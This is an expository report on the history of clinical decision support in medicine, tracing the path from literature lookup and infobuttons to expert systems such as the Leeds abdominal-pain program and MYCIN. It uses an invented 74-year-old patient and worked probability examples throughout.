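# Clinical decision support in medicine: from looking up information to proposing treatment, and what this changes for clinicians

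## What decision support is, and the steps from looking up to proposing

A clinical decision support system is software that gives a clinician knowledge or advice relevant to a particular patient's care. It may warn that two drugs interact harmfully, list possible diagnoses or draft a treatment plan. Researchers have built these systems since the early 1960s. By 2017, about 40% of American hospitals had an advanced form of them, according to *An overview of clinical decision support systems* (Sutton, Pincock and colleagues, 2020). They often run inside the electronic health record, which holds a patient's history, results, notes and orders.

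Some definitions of clinical decision support are broader than others. *SANDS* (Wright, 2007), a dissertation on how hospitals might share decision support, adopts a broad one from an American government task force. It also covers information for patients and for whole populations, as long as the information is filtered and arrives at a suitable time. Sutton and colleagues describe the traditional system more narrowly, as software that matches one patient's characteristics against a store of medical knowledge and presents an assessment or recommendation to the clinician, who decides. The narrower definition is more useful for asking how the clinician's job changes. It excludes textbooks and ordinary literature searches, which belong to information retrieval. Information retrieval means finding documents or passages that answer a question and leaving the reader to apply them to the patient.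 Some tools do a bit of both, such as a button in the record that searches for guidelines on the diagnosis the doctor has just typed.

A clinical decision support system has four parts: data about the patient, a store of medical knowledge or a trained model, a method for combining the two, and an output. In the older kind, specialists write the knowledge down as if-then rules. For example, if a doctor orders amoxicillin and the patient's allergy list contains penicillin, the program shows a warning. In the newer kind, a program extracts statistical patterns from past cases, so a clinician who doubts the output has no written rule to check.

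Faults can occur in any of the four parts. Sutton and colleagues describe a program that reminded doctors to vaccinate people who had lost their spleen, since these patients catch certain infections more easily. The program relied on the problem list, the part of the record where doctors enter standing diagnoses. Of the patients whose records contained the word "splenectomy", 71% had no such entry on that list, so no reminder appeared for them.

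Wright's dissertation shows that decision support rules can draw on a narrow range of data. He reviewed the rules at Partners HealthCare, a group of Boston hospitals, and counted each piece of logic as one rule type, however many drugs it covered. Of these rule types, 126 used laboratory results, 108 used the list of current drugs, and nine used the allergy list. None used doctors' free-text notes directly, so the rules could not take account of anything a doctor had recorded only in prose.

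### Five kinds of output

An invented patient, who returns in later periods, will help show the differences. She is 74 and has a fever and pain on passing urine. Her kidneys work poorly, she takes warfarin (a drug that slows blood clotting), and she had a rash after taking penicillin many years ago. She probably has a urinary infection that needs an antibiotic, but her history complicates the choice. The kidneys clear many antibiotics, so a normal dose may build up in her blood. Several antibiotics strengthen warfarin's effect and can make her bleed. The rash may or may not mean she has a true allergy.

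The most basic decision support retrieves a document. In Wright's example, a doctor who has entered a diagnosis of heart failure uses an Infobutton, a link inside the record, to call up guidelines on it. For the 74-year-old woman, the same link would retrieve a guideline on urinary infection. Her doctor would still have to read it, decide whether its advice applies to a patient with poor kidney function who takes warfarin, choose a drug and set the dose.

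A warning comes later, when the doctor already has a plan. In another of Wright's examples, a physician orders aspirin for a patient who takes naproxen and warfarin, and the screen shows that aspirin duplicates naproxen and raises the risk of bleeding when taken with warfarin. For our patient, one rule can check for a penicillin allergy if the doctor orders amoxicillin, and another can call for a lower dose of cefuroxime because of her kidneys. The doctor then cancels the order, picks a safer drug, or overrides the warning and goes ahead. A warning covers only the danger for which somebody wrote a rule, and the doctor still has to decide whether she needs an antibiotic at all.

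A ranked list gives the doctor several possible diagnoses. DXplain, a diagnostic program, takes a patient's findings and returns probable diseases. Sutton and colleagues cite a randomised trial of 87 family medicine residents, in which those who had DXplain reached 84% accuracy on a diagnostic test, against 74% for those without it. A list can help, but its users can still choose wrongly from it. The woman's doctor would have to decide between, say, a bladder infection and a kidney infection, order the tests that tell them apart, and consider whether the right answer is missing from the list.

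A single proposed plan, or treatment proposal, specifies a drug, dose, test or referral for a particular patient. As early as 1969, Howard Bleich built a program for disorders of the body's acid-base balance that prompted the user for missing results, then printed a note in the style of a specialist consultant, with a management plan for the treating physician to review. Wright calls it the first system to suggest therapy as well as a diagnosis. For our patient, a plan might specify one antibiotic, a dose lowered because of her kidney function, the length of the course and the date of her next warfarin blood test.

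A doctor who builds a plan from a guideline knows why each part is there, but her doctor now starts from a finished plan and has to work out the reasons for each part, check that the kidney result behind the dose is recent, and notice what the plan omits. Greenes (2014), in *Features of Computer-Based Clinical Decision Support*, gives two reasons why this checking matters. Some of what an experienced clinician knows about the patient never reaches the computer in a usable form, and the computer's model of the decision leaves out some of what physicians routinely weigh. He was writing about the software of 2014. Language models can read free-text notes, which weakens his first reason, but they have no access to what nobody wrote down.

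The last kind of output is an action that goes ahead unless someone stops it. Greenes's main example is the cardiac pacemaker, which stimulates the heart in response to the rhythm it detects, without anyone's approval. He treated such devices as rare exceptions, and in 2014 he still classed insulin pumps as machines whose settings people adjusted. Pumps that automatically adjust the dose using glucose sensor readings have since reached the market.

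The American Medical Association (AMA), which maintains the codes that American doctors use to report their services, has had to draw these lines for practical reasons. The AMA's *CPT Appendix S*, revised in May 2026, starts with "assistive" software, whose output a clinician must interpret, and "augmentative" software, which produces a score or classification that feeds into care. Above these stand three "autonomous" levels:

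- Level I: the software recommends a diagnosis or treatment, and a clinician must accept or reject it.
- Level II: the software is about to act, and a clinician has a reasonable opportunity to stop it beforehand.
- Level III: the software starts the action by itself and continues unless a clinician intervenes.

At Level I, "autonomous" means only that the software gets from data to recommendation on its own, and nothing reaches the patient without a clinician's judgment. At Level III, the clinician no longer judges each action. The AMA expects the clinician to oversee treatment across many interventions, watching whether it is meeting its goals. These categories are already used in billing. The AMA's *CPT Editorial Panel strengthens AI taxonomy to keep pace with tech* reports 43 codes classified under them, in fields that include cardiology, oncology and insulin dosing.

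### Who starts, and what happens if nobody answers

The same output can work quite differently depending on whether the clinician asked for it. Clinicians start a guideline search themselves, whereas an alert is a message that the system shows unasked when a rule or a risk score triggers it. Alerts dominated at Partners, where a new order triggered 104 of the rule types, a new laboratory result triggered 93, and only four ran at a user's request. Wright explains that alerts are appealing because many errors come from ignorance, and a doctor who has never heard of a drug interaction will not think to look it up. But alerts also interrupt clinicians, and Sutton and colleagues warn that when too many trivial ones appear, clinicians start to dismiss them all, including the important ones.

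Research on what makes these systems work has led designers towards systems that give advice without being asked and propose what to do. Wright reports a review by Kawamoto and Lobach that identified four features of successful systems: they provide support automatically, give recommendations as well as assessments, do so at the time and place of the decision, and run on a computer. Of the systems with all four features, 94% significantly improved clinical practice. This figure measures what clinicians did, so it doesn't show whether patients recovered better.

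A plan may also either need approval or take effect by default, which affects what happens if nobody reviews it promptly. The 74-year-old woman goes without an antibiotic while a proposal sits unread in an inbox. If an order instead takes effect in an hour unless somebody cancels it, she gets the antibiotic promptly, but any mistake in the order takes effect too.

Some defaults are milder. Greenes describes order screens that offer standard doses, partly to encourage doctors to choose them and partly to save time. Doctors can still type in a different dose, so the choice is formally theirs. He also describes stricter software that prevents doctors from ordering a dose outside the safe range.

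*Reasons For Physicians Not Adopting Clinical Decision Support Systems* holds that the more control the system has over the output, the less the user has. This seems too simple for treatment proposals, because a doctor whose approval is required for every plan keeps the full power to refuse but may hardly ever use it.

In this report, a gatekeeper is the clinician who decides which proposals reach the patient. In health policy, the word usually means a family doctor who controls referrals to specialists. A good gatekeeper stops wrong proposals, lets right ones through, and notices problems that no proposal covers. The main threat to this work is automation bias, the tendency to follow automated advice when it is wrong or to miss a problem because the system did not flag it.

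### The basic measures

Two measures of how well a system warns are sensitivity, the share of patients with a problem whom the system flags, and positive predictive value, the share of its warnings that are correct. A system can score high on one and low on the other.

Suppose a program screens 1,000 hospital patients for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and 50 of them have it. The program flags 40 of the 50, so its sensitivity is 80%. It also flags one in ten of the 950 patients without sepsis, which makes 95 false warnings. Of 135 warnings 40 are right, a positive predictive value of about 30%. In general, with sensitivity *s*, a share *p* of patients who have the problem, and a false-alarm rate *f* among the rest:

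positive predictive value = *s* × *p* / (*s* × *p* + *f* × (1 − *p*))

If only 10 of the 1,000 patients have sepsis, the same program produces 8 true warnings and 99 false ones, and the positive predictive value drops to about 7%. The software is no worse than before, but the doctor who answers its warnings now gets more than twelve false ones for every true one and has good reason to start ignoring them.

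The same calculations can show what share of faulty proposals a clinician catches and what share of the clinician's rejections are justified. A doctor who rejects every proposal catches all the faulty ones, but the patient gets no benefit from the sound ones.

Studies of whole systems also need to distinguish process outcomes, which are what clinicians did (tests, prescriptions and notes), from patient outcomes, which are what happened to the patient (recovery, harm or death). Sutton and colleagues describe a children's heart intensive care unit where a rule in the ordering software limited routine blood panels to one every 24 hours. Laboratory use, a process outcome, fell, with projected savings of $717,538 a year. Mortality, a patient outcome, did not rise. This makes the fall in testing welcome, because fewer tests could just as well have meant that doctors were missing things.

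### A simple story to test

According to a common account, computers used to retrieve information and clinicians decided what to do with it, whereas now computers propose what to do and clinicians approve or reject the proposal. If this is right, the nature of the clinician's job has changed recently.

*A Four-Phase Model of the Evolution of Clinical Decision Support Architectures* (Wright and Sittig, 2008) divides the history of decision support by how it connects to the rest of a hospital's software, and Wright's dissertation gives the details. Existing histories do not divide it by the steps from looking up information to proposing treatment.

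In the first phase, which began in 1959, decision support programs ran separately from other clinical systems. Anyone could build one and mail the tape to a colleague, but the user had to type in every finding, which could take well over an hour per case for one large diagnostic program. In the second phase, developers built decision support into clinical record and ordering systems, beginning with HELP at a hospital in Salt Lake City. These systems already held patient data and could show alerts without being asked, but the rules became so dependent on the local software that other hospitals could not adopt them.

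In the third phase, designers responded with common formats for writing rules, most notably the Arden Syntax of 1989. But hospitals still used different terms for the same data. One hospital's software might store a result as "Serum Potassium" and another's as "K+", so someone has to match the terms by hand before a borrowed rule will run. In the fourth phase, designers again separated decision support software from clinical record systems and connected the two through standard interfaces. One such project, SEBASTIAN, let many hospitals send patient data to the same decision support modules over the internet, but this required moving the data outside the hospital.

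These phases describe where the software runs and how it is shared, but little about what it returns. The examples here suggest that decision support did not progress simply from looking up information to proposing treatment, because full proposals came before routine warnings. Bleich's program proposed treatment in the first phase, and so did MYCIN, an expert system of the 1970s that recommended antibiotics. The second phase brought many alerts about plans that doctors had already made.

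Other accounts divide the subject differently. Middleton, Sittig and Wright (2016), in *Clinical Decision Support*, organise 25 years of progress under headings such as data, knowledge and inference. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* dates the major shift to the past decade and describes it as a move from fixed alert rules to systems that learn from clinicians' responses.

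The simple story already fits poorly with what researchers were able to build by 1969. It may better describe what ordinary clinicians consulted while treating patients. For most of the period, they seldom consulted a program of any kind.

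## Textbooks, colleagues and literature searches, up to the 2010s

While researchers were building the early programs, most doctors still answered their questions from memory, by looking in books or by asking colleagues. As late as 1996, *What clinical information do doctors need?* reported that doctors had adopted very few of the information systems built for them. One likely reason, according to the review, was that designers had not looked closely at what doctors needed to know.

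### What doctors asked

In 1985 Covell, Uman and Manning published a study of 47 physicians in office practice. The physicians said they needed a question answered about once a week, according to *Information needs in office practice*, a summary of the study by Wolters Kluwer, which now owns the reference work UpToDate. Yet in a single half day they raised 269 questions, about two for every three patients. They got answers to only 30% of these during the visit, usually from another physician or health professional.

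For *Analysis of questions asked by family doctors regarding patient care* (1999), Ely, Osheroff and colleagues observed 103 family doctors in eastern Iowa for two half days each. A researcher stood in the hallway or the doctor's office and wrote down questions between patients. The researchers had asked the doctors by letter to admit even "vague, fleeting uncertainties", such as doubt about a rash they were about to call contact dermatitis. They left out questions that the doctor could answer by checking the record or asking the patient.

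The doctors asked 1,101 questions and did not immediately pursue 702 of them. The most common reason was that the doctor, after voicing a doubt, felt able to decide using existing knowledge. When they looked for an answer, they spent a median of 60 seconds. Questions about drug doses were the only common type that they routinely looked up. They kept an average of 56 medical books each in the office, and they were most likely to get an answer from prescribing texts and other people. Only two questions led to a formal literature search.

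Ely and several of the same colleagues studied the subject again in *Answering physicians' clinical questions* (2005), this time with 48 generalist physicians. Del Fiol, Workman and Gorman later pooled 11 studies, with 7,012 questions, in *Clinical questions raised by clinicians at the point of care* (2014).

| Study | Questions per 10 patients | Share pursued | Share of all questions answered |
|---|---|---|---|
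| Covell, Uman and Manning, 1985 | about 7 | – | 30% |
| Ely and colleagues, 1999 | 3.2 | 36% | 29% |
| *Answering physicians' clinical questions*, 2005 | – | 55% | about 32% |
| *Clinical questions raised by clinicians at the point of care*, 2014 | 5.7 | 51% | about 40% |

The last two figures in the right-hand column are the share of questions doctors pursued multiplied by the share of those they answered. For the 2005 study, *Text summarization as a decision support aid* reports that doctors failed to answer 41% of the questions they pursued.

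The number of questions depends heavily on the setting and on how researchers count. Ely and colleagues cite earlier results ranging from 0.7 questions per 10 patients in private offices to 57.7 on a hospital teaching service. An observer in the hallway may also lead some doctors to hide their doubts and others to invent questions to be helpful. The share of questions answered varies much less and stays below half throughout.

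Doctors' own accounts of how often they pursue clinical questions are less reliable than observation. In *Unanswered clinical questions*, a survey published in 2017, 88% of respondents said that they often or always pursued their questions. Online databases were among the sources named by 85%, and free internet searching by 77%, a large change since the Iowa study. The habit of letting questions go had apparently changed less. *Clinical questions in primary care* (Viegas Dias, Jasmins and colleagues, 2022) still reported that clinicians searched for answers to less than half of their questions.

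All these counts also omit questions that nobody thought to ask, such as one about an unfamiliar drug interaction. *Physicians' information needs*, a 1991 study of clinical teaching, has a separate category for needs that the physician does not recognise.

### What a colleague supplies

*Examining the role of MEDLINE as a patient care information resource* reports that physicians still tended to ask a colleague first, even with far better access to published information. This is partly because asking is faster and partly because of the kind of questions physicians have. The questions in Covell's study were highly specific to the individual patient. Books contain only medical knowledge, and the 1991 study found that many needs called for that knowledge together with facts about the patient.

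The doctor of the 74-year-old woman with the urinary infection might ask a partner in the practice whether trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, a common antibiotic for such infections, would be all right. The partner may ask how bad her kidneys are, what the penicillin rash looked like, and whether she has since taken a related drug without trouble, and then give an answer specific to her. Her doctor can also argue with the answer, ask how sure the partner is, or mention something that changes the partner's mind.

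A colleague can also share responsibility. A specialist who accepts a referral takes on part of the patient's care. After a corridor conversation, the treating doctor still signs the prescription, but a second person has thought about the decision and may ask a week later how the patient is doing.

Colleagues can be out of date or confidently wrong. Ely's observers recorded whether an answer addressed the question but did not check whether it was correct, so we can't tell from their study whether colleagues were better sources than books or just quicker.

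### From the journal index to the edited summary

The research literature was much harder to consult. In 1964 the US National Library of Medicine began running MEDLARS, a computerised index of medical journals. Librarians sent in requests, the computer ran them in batches, and lists of references came back by post. MEDLINE put the index online in 1971, mainly for trained searchers. PubMed made it free to everyone in 1997.

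Searching relied on indexers, who labelled each article with headings from a fixed vocabulary. The headings for Del Fiol's review include "Information Seeking Behavior" and "Patient Care". One author may write "UTI" and another "urinary infection", but both articles get the heading "Urinary Tract Infections". The woman's doctor could combine this heading with "Warfarin" and "Anti-Bacterial Agents" to retrieve only articles with all three.

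A literature search returns a list of articles, which the doctor has to read and judge. Ely and colleagues cite a study in which medical librarians took an average of 27 minutes per question to search MEDLINE for family doctors, while the Iowa doctors saw a patient every 10 to 15 minutes. *Text summarization as a decision support aid* cites a study in which MEDLINE could answer or nearly answer 71% of clinicians' questions. But MEDLINE kept growing, with more than 750,000 articles published in it in 2014 alone, according to *Knowledge-Based Query Construction Using the CDSS Knowledge Base for Efficient Evidence Retrieval*.

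Evidence-based medicine, a movement named at McMaster University in Canada in the early 1990s, made such searching a professional duty. Its advocates asked doctors to turn a problem into an answerable question, find the relevant research, judge its quality and apply it to the patient. They also ranked the evidence for treatments, usually putting systematic reviews of randomised trials first, then single randomised trials, then observational studies, in which doctors or patients chose the treatment. Case reports and expert opinion, including a colleague's advice, come last. Randomised trials rank above observational studies because randomisation makes the groups alike on average, so a difference in recovery probably comes from the treatment.

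Trip Database's *Answering Physicians' Clinical Questions* (2006), a blog post about the 2005 study, illustrates why the ranking matters. A doctor who is unsure whether to give drug A or drug B finds a paper on MEDLINE that favours A, and prescribes A. A systematic review five papers further down the list favours B. The question counts as answered because the doctor is no longer uncertain, but the answer is wrong.

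The ranking helps less with the last step, applying the research. Antibiotic trials often exclude people with poor kidney function or interacting drugs, so the best evidence may come from patients quite unlike the woman in our example. Few doctors had time for the earlier steps. Ely, Osheroff and colleagues (2002), in *Obstacles to answering doctors' questions about patient care with evidence*, counted 59 obstacles. The doctors in the 2005 study asked for resources that stressed treatment and bottom-line advice, with lists and tables in place of long prose.

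Edited summaries came close to this. UpToDate, which began in 1992, is a collection of regularly revised articles on clinical topics, for which physicians find and appraise the research on readers' behalf. *Impact of Clinicians' Use of Electronic Knowledge Resources on Clinical and Learning* (Maggio, Aakre and colleagues, 2019) describes a comparison in which 70 clinicians answered more of their questions with UpToDate than with PubMed, and much faster. Doctors who use such summaries save time but rely on the editors' choice of studies, which they rarely check.

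### A query built from the open record

The doctor still had to leave the patient's record, open the reference work and type in a search. The infobutton, which Columbia University developed in the 1990s, removes these steps. *Context-sensitive decision support (infobuttons) in electronic health records* (Cook, Teixeira and colleagues, 2016) reports that American health records later had to include infobuttons to be certified under a government incentive programme.

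Designers have to guess the question in advance. Doupi and Cimino (1999), in *On-line Medication Information for Patients*, began work on a pharmacy infobutton by collecting the questions users were likely to ask, partly from questions people had already sent to medical websites. A program called an infobutton manager stores the links between situations and sources, as *Usability and Acceptance of the Librarian Infobutton Tailoring Environment* explains. HL7 (2019), which sets standards for exchanging health data, publishes a common format for the request so that one hospital's record system can query another organisation's reference work.

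If the woman's doctor starts to order trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole and clicks the infobutton beside it, the query might contain the following:

| Part of the query | Value | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Main topic | trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole | the drug on the order screen |
| Task | entering a drug order | the screen that is open |
| Patient | woman, 74 | the record |
| Reader | physician | the login |
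| Subtopic | dose in kidney disease | the link that the doctor picks |

The manager finds sources that cover this subtopic and returns a link, ideally to the right paragraph of a drug reference. This saves typing, but the query does not include the patient's latest kidney result, her warfarin or her rash. The doctor still has to read the kidney result in the record, find the matching line in the dosing table, and think to open a second link about warfarin, whose effect this antibiotic strengthens.

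### Whether looking things up helped

Westbrook, Coiera and Gosling (2005), in *Do Online Information Retrieval Systems Help Experienced Clinicians Answer Clinical Questions?*, tested 75 hospital doctors, family practitioners and senior nurses in a computer laboratory. The clinicians answered questions about eight clinical scenarios, first unaided and then with an online library, giving 600 answers each time. The share of correct answers rose from 29% to 50%. Accuracy differed between the professional groups before they searched, but not significantly afterwards.

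Some of the gain may have come from thinking about the same question twice, because no comparison group answered twice without searching. Half the answers were also still wrong, even though the clinicians had access to the library. Westbrook and her colleagues found that using the system led to errors in a small proportion of cases. McKibbon and Fridsma let clinicians use their preferred online sources and found that 11% of answers went from right to wrong after a search. In two experiments with MEDLINE, the figures were 4.5% and 10.5%. The risk of being led away from a correct answer therefore existed well before software offered answers unasked.

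The broadest evidence on how electronic reference works affect real care is a review of 25 studies by Maggio and colleagues. They express effects in standard deviations, which puts different measures on one scale. Access to these works improved clinicians' behaviour by 0.47 standard deviations compared with having no such resource, and patient outcomes by 0.19, which is small by the usual convention. Results varied widely between studies. Only five of the 25 were randomised, and ten had potential conflicts of interest, such as funding from the publisher.

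In one study in this review, clinicians followed a local resource's antibiotic suggestions far more often when they had chosen to open the resource than when the system displayed the suggestions automatically. This seems to contradict Kawamoto and Lobach, who listed automatic delivery among the features of successful systems in their review of decision support. But the two findings may be compatible. A doctor who asks for advice is probably undecided and willing to take it, whereas automatic advice also reaches doctors who have already made up their minds, including some who are wrong.

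*Use of UpToDate and Outcomes in US Hospitals* (Isaac, Zheng and Jha, 2012) compared 1,017 hospitals that used UpToDate at some point from 2004 to 2006 with 2,305 that did not, using records from Medicare, the federal insurance scheme mainly for people over 65. After adjustment for how ill the patients were, 9.0% died within 30 days in the UpToDate hospitals and 9.1% in the others. The average stay was 5.6 days in the UpToDate hospitals and 5.7 days in the others. Mortality was significantly lower in the UpToDate hospitals for heart attack, pneumonia and gastrointestinal bleeding, but not for heart failure, stroke or hip fracture.

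These figures can't show that UpToDate saved lives. Hospitals chose whether to subscribe, and 19% of subscribers were teaching hospitals, compared with 4% of non-subscribers. Isaac and colleagues adjusted for this and other recorded differences, and compared hospitals with themselves before and after adoption. But they could not adjust for unrecorded factors, such as a good medical library or a habit of continuous learning, which might explain both the subscription and the better results. Their data also showed only when each hospital started using UpToDate, not whether doctors consulted it for particular patients.

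They cite two findings in favour of a real effect. Hospitals that had used UpToDate for longer had shorter stays, and gains on measures of care quality appeared mainly in smaller and non-teaching hospitals, where good information may have been scarcer. The first finding is weaker evidence than it seems, because better-run hospitals may have subscribed earlier. UpToDate paid for the study but had no part in its design or writing. Maggio and colleagues report that an earlier study of American hospitals, also funded by UpToDate, found no significant difference in mortality.

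UpToDate nevertheless advertised the result as "11,500 lives saved over a three-year period". Isaac and colleagues had calculated that about 5,550 fewer patients a year would die if the remaining hospitals achieved the same reduction. They called the evidence that UpToDate led to better care "not definitive".

### Advice inside the reference work

With all of these sources, someone else summarised what was known about a kind of patient, and the clinician judged whether it applied to their own patient. According to *Beyond the threshold*, clinicians reached guidelines during care mainly through UpToDate and its competitors, which largely lacked patient-specific features.

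UpToDate's articles also recommended treatments, long before tools such as OpenEvidence used language models to answer doctors' questions. The editors graded their recommendations with a number for strength, 1 for strong and 2 for weak, and a letter from A to C for the quality of the evidence. A treatment graded 1A suits nearly everyone with the condition. A grade of 2C means that the editors lean towards the treatment but the evidence is poor, and another choice may be just as reasonable for a given patient.

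A doctor with ten minutes per patient can scroll straight to the graded recommendation and prescribe what it suggests. This is already close to approving a proposed treatment, except that the editors wrote the recommendation for a typical patient. For the woman with the urinary infection, only her doctor can notice that the recommended drug is a poor choice given her kidney function and the warfarin she takes.

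## Expert systems that gave diagnoses and treatments, 1959 to 1990

Since the late 1950s, researchers had been trying to calculate an answer for a particular patient, rather than write for a typical one as UpToDate's editors did. Ledley and Lusted (1959), in *Reasoning foundations of medical diagnosis*, showed how this might work. They first used logic to find every combination of diseases consistent with the patient's findings. Several combinations usually remain, so they ranked them by probability. Their plan already included choosing a treatment, which they did with value theory, a method for making choices whose results are uncertain, by weighing how good or bad each possible result would be.

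### A Bayes calculation with two findings

The ranking relies on Bayes' rule, which combines how common a disease is with how often it causes the findings. In an invented example, 300 people come to a hospital with sudden abdominal pain. Of these, 100 have appendicitis and 200 have pain that will settle by itself. The doctor looks for two findings: pain that began near the navel and moved to the lower right, and rebound tenderness, which is pain when the examining hand lifts off.

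| | Appendicitis | Harmless pain |
|---|---|---|
| All patients | 100 | 200 |
| Pain that moved (60% and 15%) | 60 | 30 |
| Rebound tenderness as well (70% and 20%) | 42 | 6 |

Of the 48 patients with both findings, 42 have appendicitis, a probability of 87.5%. In general, for a disease *D* and findings *a* and *b*:

P(*D* given *a* and *b*) = P(*D*) × P(*a* given *D*) × P(*b* given *D*) / (the same product, added up over all the possible diseases)

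The formula assumes that, among patients with the same disease, one finding does not make the other more likely. This is often false. If 15 of the 30 people with harmless pain that moved also had rebound tenderness, instead of 6, the probability of appendicitis would fall to 74%.

Such an error doesn't necessarily change the treatment. If delaying a necessary operation does four times as much harm as removing a healthy appendix, the surgeon should operate whenever the probability of appendicitis is above 20%. Both 74% and 87.5% are well above that threshold.

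### Abdominal pain in Leeds

Tim de Dombal and his colleagues at the University of Leeds applied this method to real patients. *Computer-aided Diagnosis* (Horrocks, McCann and colleagues, 1972) describes a terminal in a busy clinical department linked to a mainframe computer. Doctors filled in a form about the patient's history and examination, and the computer printed a probability for each of seven diagnoses, including "non-specific abdominal pain" for patients in whom nobody found a cause that needed surgery.

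The program relied on counts from past patients rather than knowledge written down by specialists, so it was not an expert system in the strict sense. To test whether specialists' knowledge would work instead, the team ran it on 472 patients, first with data from 600 earlier patients and then with probabilities estimated by six clinicians (Leaper, Horrocks and colleagues, 1972, *Computer-Assisted Diagnosis of Abdominal Pain using “Estimates” Provided by Clinicians*). With the real data, it did significantly better than unaided clinicians. Hasman's later commentary on the Leeds work, *Computer-Aided Diagnosis of Abdominal Pain*, reports that the program's performance dropped significantly with the estimates.

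In 1971 the team compared the program with the doctors on one surgical unit in 304 patients. The program received the data that the registrar, a surgeon in training, collected on first seeing each patient. The doctors did not see its output.

| Who made the diagnosis | Share correct |
|---|---|
| House surgeons, the most junior doctors | 72.2% |
| Registrars | 77.0% |
| Most senior clinician to see the patient | 79.6% |
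| Computer | 91.8% |

The program classified 84 of the 85 cases of appendicitis correctly. Following it blindly would have led to six needless operations for suspected appendicitis, whereas the surgeons performed more than twenty. But it could choose only from its list of diagnoses, and eight patients needed urgent surgery for conditions that were not on it, such as a bleeding ovarian cyst. The list would not have helped our 74-year-old woman much either, because the team counted urinary infections as non-specific pain. The team left treatment entirely to the clinician and compared the program to a stethoscope, whose evidence a doctor is free to disregard.

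The doctors seem to have learned from working alongside the system. Wilson, Horrocks and colleagues tested a simpler version with staff who had not used the original (*Simplified computer-aided diagnosis of acute abdominal pain*, 1975). The accuracy of the clinicians' unaided diagnoses rose from 73% to 84% over five months, then fell back when the researchers withdrew the computer's feedback.

### The same program in other hospitals

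The largest trial took place in eight British centres, with more than 250 doctors and 16,737 patients. *Computer aided diagnosis of acute abdominal pain* (Adams, Chan and colleagues, 1986) compared the periods before and after the system arrived. The first doctor's diagnosis was right in 45.6% of cases before and 65.3% after. Among patients with appendicitis, the share whose appendix had burst before surgery fell from 23.7% to 11.5%. Mortality fell from 1.20% to 0.92%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

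Much of the improvement came from the paper form. In the four centres that tested the parts separately, forms alone raised initial accuracy from 45.7% to 56.7%, and forms with a computer raised it to 64.8%. A form makes a hurried junior doctor ask about everything on it. The researchers also counted a missing diagnosis as an error, and the doctors who saw patients first left 2% of cases without a diagnosis, down from 14%. Since the researchers did not assign patients or doctors to the system at random, other changes in the hospitals may also have contributed.

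The program's top diagnosis was right in only 68.2% of the cases where doctors used it and the final diagnosis was known. This was far below the 91.8% in Leeds, but doctors often skipped the computer for obvious cases, so the remaining ones were harder. In *How Accurate is Computer-Aided Diagnosis?* (1989), Graham Sutton tested the program on 6,962 cases at three Scottish hospitals. It was right in 48% to 59% of them, and an amended version in 56% to 62%, while clinicians were right in 65%. He concluded that such programs had no useful role in diagnosing abdominal pain. His review *Computer-Aided Diagnosis* (1989) accepts that patients did better where hospitals introduced the system, but credits much of the improvement to the forms and some to the feedback doctors received on their results.

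Hasman explains that a program may become less accurate when it moves to another hospital because hospitals receive different mixes of patients, depending on whom family doctors refer. In the invented example, suppose a second hospital sees only 30 cases of appendicitis among 300 patients. The same two findings then mean a 61% chance of appendicitis, but a program using the first hospital's counts still prints 87.5%. Doctors in different places also interpreted the words on the form differently, so they sometimes ticked the same box for different findings.

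Even an accurate program took too long to use. According to Hasman, a prediction on a desktop computer took the clinician five minutes, too long for someone seeing 15 to 20 patients a day. Clyma and Lancaster's *Computer aided diagnosis of abdominal pain* (1993) followed a trial in seven health districts in north-west England, only two of which still used the system routinely after 12 months.

### MYCIN, which recommended antibiotics

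Edward Shortliffe and his colleagues built MYCIN at Stanford University in the 1970s. This expert system diagnosed infections and then proposed treatment. It first covered bacteria in the blood and later meningitis, an infection of the membranes around the brain. Doctors often have to treat such infections before the laboratory has identified the organism. MYCIN would have covered the 74-year-old woman's infection if it had spread from her bladder to her blood.

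MYCIN's knowledge consisted of several hundred if-then rules. Under one rule, if an organism stains Gram-negative in a standard laboratory test, is rod-shaped and grows without oxygen, this is suggestive evidence, with a strength of 0.6, that it is *Bacteroides*. *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments* describes how engineers help specialists build such a system, which other people later use to get advice.

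The program applied its rules by backward chaining, which means starting from the conclusion it needs and working back to the facts:

1. The main rule calls for treatment if the patient has an organism that requires it, so the program must first find out which organisms are likely.
2. It collects every rule that ends in the identity of an organism, including the *Bacteroides* rule.
3. To apply that rule, it needs the stain, the shape and the growth conditions. If another rule can supply one of these, it works back through that rule too.
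4. If no rule can settle a point, the program prints a question, such as what the stain showed. The doctor types the answer, or "unknown", and can say how certain it is.
5. The program applies the rule, adds the result to the evidence for that organism and goes on to the next rule.

This kept the questions relevant, but the program controlled their order, and a doctor who thought something else mattered had to wait for it to come up. A doctor using MYCIN could type "WHY" to see the rule behind a question, then check whether the stain result was right and whether the rule made sense. The rule did not include the specialist's reasons for writing it or for choosing 0.6. Scott, Clancey and colleagues (1977), in *Explanation Capabilities of Production-Based Consultation Systems*, argued that both experts and non-experts are more likely to accept a system that can explain its reasoning.

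To choose the drugs, the program listed every organism likely enough to need treatment, because leaving out the second most likely one could kill the patient. It looked up which drugs usually worked against each organism and searched for a small set that covered them all. It then checked for allergies and other reasons to avoid a drug, and adjusted the dose for poor kidney function. The doctor could reject the result and ask for an alternative. For our patient, the program would have counted the rash against penicillins and lowered the dose because of her kidney result. It would have considered her warfarin only if someone had written a rule about it.

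### Certainty factors and their critics

Each rule's strength is a certainty factor, a number from −1 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). Shortliffe and his colleague Bruce Buchanan chose these numbers over probabilities partly because they lacked the data that Bayes' rule needs. The specialists also objected that, with probabilities, a finding that supported a diagnosis with a strength of 0.6 would have to support the opposite with a strength of 0.4.

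When two rules support the same conclusion with strengths *x* and *y*, the combined certainty is:

*x* + *y* × (1 − *x*)

Suppose one rule supports *E. coli*, a common cause of urinary infections, with a strength of 0.6, and another supports it with a strength of 0.5. The first rule falls 0.4 short of certainty, and the second closes half of that gap, so the combined strength is 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.8. The order makes no difference, since 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.5 is also 0.8.

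Shortliffe and Buchanan defined a supporting certainty factor as the rise in probability divided by one minus the starting probability, which is the share of the remaining doubt that the evidence removes. This 0.8 is therefore not an 80% chance of *E. coli*. In 1976 J. Barclay Adams showed that certainty factors can rank diagnoses wrongly. Suppose the evidence raises the probability of one disease from 80% to 90%, and of another, which the patient may have at the same time, from 20% to 80%. The first disease gets 0.1 / 0.2 = 0.5 and the second gets 0.6 / 0.8 = 0.75, so the second ranks higher although it is less probable.

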